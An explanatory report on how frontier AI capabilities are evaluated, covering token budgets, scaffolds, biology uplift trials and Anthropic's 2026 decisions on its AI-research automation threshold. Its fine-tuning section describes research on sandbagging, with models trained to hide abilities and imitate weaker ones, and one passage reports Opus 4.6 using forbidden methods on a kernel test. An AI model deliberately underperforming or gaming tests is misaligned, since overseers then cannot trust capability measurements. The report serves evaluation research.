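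Larger token budgets have revealed less hidden ability on software tests, at least beyond the budgets that evaluators already use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raising the limit on SWE-Bench Pro from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points, while raising it on FrontierMath from the usual 1 million to 10 million added nearly 12. METR also found that going from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed Opus 4.5's time horizon with Anthropic's programming tool. Software scores do rise with the budget when it starts low, and AISI reports a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

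Evaluators can check whether a budget is large enough by plotting the score against the tokens used. If the score is still rising at the limit, it is a lower bound on what the model could do. The scores of all ten models that AISI tested on its capture-the-flag tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens. Irregular suggests also calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. As the budget grows, this figure falls at first because the model gets enough tokens to finish some tasks, then rises as more of the money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a reasonable guide to what an attacker would choose to spend, but it may be well below the budget needed to show the most a model can do.

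### Further training

Evaluators can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the task. It is hard to tell whether this brings out everything the model can do, because nobody knows the full ability of a model that performs badly. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability on purpose. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

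Training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on examples that were often wrong recovered less, however many the researchers used. If the researchers could at least recognise good answers, they could usually recover most of the performance by rewarding the model for producing them. They caution that fine-tuning may be unreliable for a model whose hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples. This could be a problem for the highest capability thresholds, which concern abilities few people have.

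Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) returned to the question with a larger model in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Training on one correct example from the test restored full performance in every model that was hiding an ability. Changing the prompt did not reliably do this, and neither training on examples from other tests nor training the models not to refuse worked. The researchers recommend that developers train on examples from the test as a precaution.

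The one-example training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not deliberately underperforming, so a gain after fine-tuning does not prove that a model was doing so. Both studies also used models that researchers had trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be easier to restore the full performance of these models than that of a model that underperforms deliberately without having been trained to.

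Fine-tuning may reveal an ability or teach it. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is a fair way to elicit translation, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies part of the skill. One training example can hardly teach a model to program, so a large gain from one example suggests that the skill was already there, while a gain from thousands may be new learning. For a threshold test, this distinction matters less than whether an attacker could do the same training. An attacker could do so if the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), if somebody steals them, or if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

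### The kernel task

Anthropic found a large scaffold effect in February 2026, when it tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. One task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that does basic calculations on a chip. Faster kernels let a company train and run AI models with less computing power, so the skill is directly relevant to the threshold.

The pass mark was a 100-fold speed-up. Anthropic also estimated that an expert would need about one hour to achieve a 4-fold speed-up, 8 hours for 200-fold and 40 hours for 300-fold. The table gives each model's best speed-up, including the later scores from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

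| Model | Standard scaffold | Experimental scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252× | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190× | 427× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399× | Not given |

Opus 4.6 passed with either scaffold, and even its average speed-up with the standard one was more than 100-fold. But the experimental scaffold more than doubled its best speed-up, from one that would take an expert just under a day to one that would take more than a week. Mythos Preview, the next model, used the standard scaffold and improved on Opus 4.6 by slightly less than the experimental scaffold did.

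Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 interprets the difference as a sign of "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling rather than fundamental model limitations". An overhang is ability that a model has but its usual tools do not bring out. The result was one reason Anthropic called its case for placing Opus 4.6 below the AI research threshold more tenuous than the case for any earlier model.

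That reading is plausible, since the model was the same in both cases. But these are the best results from many attempts, and a best result can depend on one lucky run. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 did substantially better on this task than earlier models, yet with the standard scaffold its best speed-up was lower than Opus 4.5's. The averages are probably a better guide to how the two models ordinarily perform, while the best results better indicate what somebody could achieve by trying repeatedly. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 consistently used forbidden methods in two parts of a kernel test, but did not think such problems changed the overall picture. For the Mythos Preview card, human reviewers checked every run that produced a best score.

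### Retesting older models

When both the model and the setup change, a higher score could be due to either. With the same scaffold, Opus 4.6's best speed-up was about 25% lower than Opus 4.5's. But if Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 only with the standard scaffold and Opus 4.6 only with the experimental one, the best speed-up would have risen from 252-fold to 427-fold, and Opus 4.6 would have looked about 70% better.

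Evaluators can separate a model's improvement from the effect of a new setup by running the older model with that setup. If the older model still fails where the new one passes, the new model has probably improved. If the older model now passes too, the result reflects the setup or the task.

Sometimes both the model and the budget have changed between tests. AISI found that one recent model's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks grew from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, while the horizon at the frontier grew from about 2 hours to 14. Comparing the weaker model at the small budget with the frontier at the large one would give an apparent 21-fold improvement. With equal budgets, the gap is about threefold at the small budget and 3.5-fold at the large one. Most of the apparent improvement would therefore come from the budget, but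 the newer models also make better use of a larger budget, so testing both only at the small one would slightly understate the progress.

Anthropic found that a fault in its software had limited models to 200,000 tokens of working context (the text a model can take into account at once), even those that could handle a million. If only Mythos Preview had run without the fault, part of its lead over Opus 4.6 might have come from the extra context, so Anthropic reran the AI research tests on Opus 4.6. The updated scores, published in the Mythos Preview system card, hardly differ from the originals. The best kernel speed-up is still 190-fold, and the error on a forecasting task fell only from 5.86 to 5.8, compared with 4.55 for Mythos Preview. Several other scores are identical to the last published digit, which would be odd for entirely new runs, so Anthropic may have kept the better of the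 old and new results. Either way, the extra context does not explain Mythos Preview's lead.

Retesting models on a single task can still mislead. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, even while their overall scores rise. Using the same setup for both models may also be unfair to one of them. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with one of METR's two standard scaffolds and GPT-5 did better with the other. If evaluators develop a new scaffold by fixing the newest model's failures, the older model may do badly with it for reasons unrelated to ability. Evaluators can reduce this risk by trying several setups on each model and comparing the best results, but that takes more time and money for every older model they include.

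## Checking test scores against laboratory trials in biology

In a hacking test, evaluators can run a model's attack and see whether it works. They can't do this with most biology tests, because the model only produces text and a person would have to do the laboratory work. Better elicitation may raise the model's score without showing that anybody could do more with its help. Uplift trials measure that help by comparing people who do a task with a model to people who do it without one.

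In 2025, the leading models outscored expert virologists on a hard written test. That summer, novices with access to such models completed a sequence of laboratory tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

### What the written tests cover

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a 2025 review of eight AI companies, describes the three public tests those companies used most often. WMDP consists of textbook-style multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and the options often reveal the correct answer. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers general research skills such as reading figures, understanding protocols and working with DNA sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers how to fix problems in virology experiments, often with an image to interpret.

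Epoch AI considers the virology test much more informative than the other two. It is meant to test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down, and its designers tried to write questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet. It is also very hard. Even with internet access, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

LAB-Bench draws on published information about general biology. Its protocol questions require models to find mistakes that the designers inserted into public protocols. Epoch AI doubts that these resemble the mistakes people actually make, and points out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. It considers WMDP even further from practical work than LAB-Bench.

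The virology test is also harder to pass by guessing. In the version Anthropic uses, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. On a question with five statements, a random guess would succeed about once in 32 attempts, compared with once in four on WMDP.

Even so, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average by early 2025, and Anthropic declared the test saturated. The pass mark was no longer useful because every new model was above it, but the test could still distinguish between models. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 48.3% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.4%.

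Epoch AI argues that a poor score on these tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a good score is highly ambiguous. The tests leave out hands-on skill, which some sceptics regard as the main barrier to making a weapon. They also leave out the difficulty of getting access to a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had to interpret ambiguous scores like these when deciding whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

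One of Anthropic's main pieces of evidence was an uplift trial in planning. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used ordinary internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated a 2.53-fold uplift from Opus 4. It had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable and that 5-fold would create significant additional risk. The uplift from Opus 4 was below 2.8-fold, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

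This caution was reasonable. With a control score of 25%, the Opus 4 group needed 70% to reach the 2.8-fold line, and it scored 63%. If the control group had averaged 22%, that 63% would have been an uplift of almost 2.9-fold. A three-point difference could easily arise by chance in groups this small, and Anthropic reported a range of 13 points either side of both averages.

The upper line is harder to understand because, as Epoch AI noticed, five times 25% is 125%. Anthropic had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if this means 80 percentage points, it would require a score of 105%. Anthropic did not publish the grading rubric or say whether scores could exceed 100%. If 100% was the maximum, even a perfect plan would have fallen short of both criteria, so the trial could have cleared a model or been inconclusive, but could not have shown that the model was dangerous.

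Anthropic's other results were mixed. For two long virology tasks, it set a threshold of 80% for showing that a model had the ability and 50% for ruling the ability out. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, with up to five attempts. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, well short of the 27 that would have worried Anthropic and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the model found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have defeated many attackers. Everybody in the planning trial, with or without Claude, made at least one critical mistake.

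Anthropic switched on the level 3 safeguards anyway. It said in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them, and might remove them if further testing showed the model to be below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, similarly told Perrigo in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

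Epoch AI thought the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but still considered Anthropic's decision to apply safeguards largely justified. These views are compatible because Anthropic's rule required safeguards whenever the evidence was too weak to clear the model.

### Novices in a real laboratory

A written plan is a weak guide to what its writer could do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that measured laboratory work directly. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Participants worked on their own for up to 39 four-hour sessions between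 June and August 2025.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three represented the core of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols. They had to work out which materials to use, and could try each task as often as they liked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

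| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the result for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was larger and significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The group with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four of the tasks, a larger share of the model group got through, which suggests that the models helped people make progress even when they did not finish a task.

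The trial was too small to settle the main question. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the result is compatible with models more than doubling the chance of success or cutting it to a quarter. Even if models had roughly doubled the rate, from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

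Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So some benefit is likely, but a very large one is unlikely, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, those with access to models came to think that the models helped them less, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

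### Easy tests or a weak trial

One explanation for the gap is that the written tests were too easy. Experts found them hard, but the tests left out much of what makes the work difficult for a novice. Experts write the questions in precise technical language and include the information needed to answer them. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognize a wrong answer.

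Another explanation is that participants did not use the models to their full ability. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret images. But people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. More use alone would probably not have closed the gap, though better prompting might have narrowed it.

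The DNA task provides evidence for both explanations. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which requires only a computer, and then join them in the laboratory. According to the original analysis, of the 60 people with models who ordered any materials, 56 ordered the correct ones, but only 12 finished the task. The laboratory work therefore seemed to have stopped most of them.

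In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many people had ordered several pieces of DNA, some of them wrong. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 people had a chance of succeeding in the laboratory, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original figures. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the other 31 might have failed in the laboratory even with the right materials.

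Much of the problem was that the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. Yet Opus 4, which was available in the trial, had matched or beaten the human baseline on LAB-Bench's questions about the same kind of DNA work. Its test score overstated how much it would help a novice. Part of the reason may be that a novice's prompts are usually worse than an examiner's questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts much less well than 2026 models do.

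The newer models also no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. This is a strong reason not to apply the trial's 1.4-fold estimate to current models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating that estimate as a worst case. SecureBio has some interest in the outcome because it designs written biology tests, but its recount of the failures relies on what participants wrote at the time.

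The type of task matters as well as the model. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

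That interval starts just above where the laboratory trial's interval ends. The two studies measured different things, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but both involved novices. Lack of expertise therefore cannot fully explain the weak laboratory result. The models in Zhang's study often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were also not getting the best from the models.

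It is still unclear how long a lack of hands-on skill would hold an attacker back. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an October 2026 article from SecureBio, that people often treat very different skills as one barrier. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills.

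The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks in eight weeks, in a laboratory that someone else had equipped and stocked. An attacker would have to arrange the laboratory and supplies, though a determined one might keep trying for much longer than eight weeks.

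Both explanations therefore seem partly right. The written tests overstated what mid-2025 models could do for a novice, and the trial probably understates what 2026 models could do, especially for someone who knows how to use them. Test designers have started to address the first problem. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test based on raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks, because charts and images chosen for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of ordinary results. This should make the questions more realistic, but the model still only has to interpret data.

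### Trained biologists with a stronger model

Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Mythos Preview involved a stronger model and more skilled users. In one trial, biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

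The table compares this trial with Anthropic's automated tests. The marks are the levels at which Anthropic would call a result notable.

| Test | Mark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% or more | 48.3% | 57.4% |
| First long virology task | Above 80% | 79% | 81% |
| Second long virology task | Above 80% | 91% | 94% |
| Average critical failures in biologists' protocols | Below 1.8 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

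Mythos Preview passed all three automated tests, but the biologists who used it made more than twice as many critical failures as the threshold allowed. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures, the same as the best attempt with Opus 4.6. The two models gave the same result if judged only by whether the procedure would have worked. Counting failures is more informative because it shows how much a user would still have to fix.

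The drop from 6.6 to 4.3 probably reflects a real improvement, but the groups had only 10 and 12 people. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6. This could be chance, or because that group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols on its own, with extra tools, and they averaged 4.0 critical failures. Working with biologists therefore made little difference to the average, so it is unlikely that poor prompting kept the model from writing a much better protocol.

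Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate how much the model would help somebody cause a biological or chemical catastrophe. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant saving an expert meaningful time and 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. The specialists found that the model was very good at summarising research across fields, but that it tended to propose overcomplicated plans, expressed too much confidence in speculative ideas and rarely challenged a user's mistaken assumptions. One cautioned that the model may seem most helpful in the fields a user knows least about, because the user can't spot its errors there.

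Anthropic had decided in advance that a median rating of 2 would be a meaningful sign that the model could help people with basic training make known weapons. The higher threshold, for new kinds of weapon, required at least a third of the experts to give a 4. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the higher threshold, but said it was hard to be confident either way about the lower one. The company kept strong safeguards in place.

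### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had described this problem in general terms two months earlier, when it introduced version 3.0 of its policy. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case from them that the risk is low, though the passes aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

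Laboratory trials have not resolved how to interpret test scores in biology. Anthropic supported one trial and found the results ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. OpenAI released GPT-5 while participants in Active Site's trial were still at work, and by the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. A trial can still show whether a type of written test predicts practical success, and that finding may remain useful after the models in the trial are outdated, but it can't establish whether a developer's next model is safe.

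A company can respond to ambiguous test results by adding safeguards to its own models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, but persuading others to act is much harder. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and competitors, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

### A new definition for novel weapons

A threshold's wording can also create ambiguity. Until May 2026, Anthropic's higher biological threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams develop novel weapons. In the report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, the threshold already covered this model and many others, because they made such teams more productive in general. It said it had meant a much bigger change, like having constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise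 the wording.

Under the new definition, a model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist. Footnotes in the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), describe the relevant kind of team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top universities. The team must be able to use the model for the whole process, from design to deployment, and what it can do with the model is compared with what it could have done using the best AI models of 2023.

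The revised threshold is stricter because saving an expert's time no longer counts. It is also broader because it now includes any weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19, while the old definition covered only far worse ones.

Anthropic said it changed the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern", and the timing gives this some support. The specialists who rated Mythos Preview in April were already using the standard of a world-leading expert, so the new wording mostly recorded a test that Anthropic had been applying. But Anthropic made the change after conceding that existing models met the old threshold's literal wording, which looks like changing the standard to suit the models. Outsiders also had to learn from a model's safety report that the published threshold was not quite the one in use.

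## Deciding whether AI can automate AI research once the tests are passed

Anthropic can see how much its models help with AI research without running a laboratory trial, because its staff use them for that work every day. The question has still been hard to answer. During 2026 its models passed most of its automated tests of AI research, so the company came to rely on its staff's opinions of each model and on how fast the models were improving. For most of the year it judged each new model to be below its threshold, but in November it announced that the threshold had been met.

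### Two ways to meet the threshold

The worry is that a model good at AI research would help build a better model, which would help build a better one still. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the risk report Anthropic published in August, quotes the report's most serious scenario. In it, progress compounds until one year brings the equivalent of scaling up AI development by a factor of a thousand to ten billion.

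Anthropic's current policy sets the threshold far below this, and a company can meet it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also be a plausible cause of the doubling, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic treats a doubling as a possible early warning, not as proof that the danger has arrived.

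If models made each researcher much faster, a company could double its pace of progress and still need all of its researchers. Neither condition is easy to check with a set of tasks, because the first concerns whole jobs and the second concerns the company's overall progress, to which any one model contributes only part.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it asked the narrower question of whether a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher.

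### A survey of 16 staff

Opus 4.6 had passed most of the relevant tests, including one on speeding up a chip program. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%.

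Five people gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR found several problems with Anthropic's survey. Respondents who put the chance at 1% and those who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box, although a company trying to rule out a catastrophe needs to tell those answers apart. Anthropic also told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" the threshold, and it labelled the key table as covering abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have nudged people towards low answers.

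Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so nobody would have corrected a misreading that made the model look weaker. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and in its original review METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the published report.

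A better survey might not have solved the problem. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity left it sceptical that people can judge the effect on their own work. But METR (2026) reported in a February update that 30% to 50% of developers were withholding some tasks from a trial because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the results probably understated the benefit.

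METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and data on its models' progress, which METR found useful but not sufficient. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

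So the conclusion was probably right, but some of the best evidence for it came from months of uneventful public use after Anthropic released the model. A developer doesn't have that evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

METR's other main objection was to the question itself, because progress could become much faster even if models didn't automate the whole job. For example, models might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results, while people only chose the direction of the research. METR suggested that Anthropic watch for this by tracking measures such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research. It also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%.

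### The slope ratio

In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, and one of them thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also gave examples of the model failing in daily work. Such examples show that a model can make serious mistakes, but not how often it makes them, and a list of a junior researcher's worst mistakes might not look much better.

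The system card for Mythos Preview added a measure of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The company has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmark results into one score for each model. Anthropic plotted the scores against time, chose a date as a breakpoint, and compared the trend on either side:

slope ratio = (points gained per month after the breakpoint) / (points gained per month before it)

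A ratio of 1 means the pace of progress hasn't changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. Anthropic found ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

An invented example shows why the breakpoint matters so much. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and five models in a row score 100, 103, 106, 109 and 118. With the breakpoint at the fourth model, the pace goes from one point a month to three, so the ratio is 3. With the breakpoint at the third model, the last two gains are averaged together and the ratio is 2. With the breakpoint at the second model, a line fitted to the scores from that model onward gives a ratio of 1.6. All of the acceleration comes from the last model. If a sixth model then scored 121, progress would be back to one point a month, and the jump would have been a one-time event.

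Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cautioned that Mythos Preview was a single data point and may have benefited from unusually large amounts of computing power in training. How often companies release models can also distort the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* prepares its data in four ways to guard against this. One fills in the scores between record-setting models with a straight line, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress.

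Most of Anthropic's range was above 2, so the decision depended largely on what had caused the faster pace. Anthropic attributed it to advances made by human researchers. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a digest of this part of the system card, adds that the slope reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, which the model could not have done, and does not show how much the model will speed up work on its successors. The score was also less certain than earlier ones because most benchmarks were too easy for the model.

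Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since its researchers know which ideas produced the improvement. Outsiders could check the ratio if they had the scores, but not whether people or AI came up with the ideas.

### The August risk report

By August, Anthropic had a stronger model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was also seeing signs of acceleration in automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered Model 2 and included an updated definition of the AI research threshold.

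Anthropic had also built a new internal test, CoBench, from research problems its staff had already solved. A model has to find the root cause of each problem. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, and estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
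| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's mark for replacing research staff | 85% |

CoBench is closer to the staff's real work than a public benchmark, and its answers are less likely to have leaked because it is internal. But someone had already decided that each problem was worth solving and had found the answer, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can choose what to work on. Anthropic also removed the problems that Mythos Preview found easy, which made the scores lower than they would have been on a random sample of the staff's work.

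Mowshowitz points out that Model 2 was well ahead on CoBench but only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capabilities index, which he equates with about a month of progress. He agrees that it could not replace the whole research staff, but notes that a substantial number of engineers now thought models might fully replace junior employees within several months. The failures Anthropic described also seemed to him no worse than a junior employee's. If Anthropic had still been asking February's question about entry-level researchers in August, it would have found the threshold much harder to rule out.

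The report was less clear about the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR was allowed to read. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Its central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version.

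No measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess but didn't show how close that guess was to the threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

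On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and said that the model was well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and that its ability to speed up research was in line with current trends. The second statement is not very reassuring, because the trend was by then close to the threshold.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

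The published part of the evidence is mainly another slope ratio. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures:

| Analysis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

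METR called its conclusion highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It offered two explanations for the lower result when all developers were included. Scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The objection that Mythos Preview was a single jump applies less to this estimate than to April's. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one step up at Mythos and no other change of pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are counted. Including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

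Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The policy requires only that automation is a plausible cause of the doubling, and an 80% share fits that wording fairly well, though a strict reader might say that 1.7 falls short of the threshold.

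Readers cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted it along with most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. One reason to take the conclusion seriously anyway is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

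### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, argued on 6 November that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already met it.

Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Yet in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that the model had not met the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discussed this part of the card under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's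 name for the risk from automated research.

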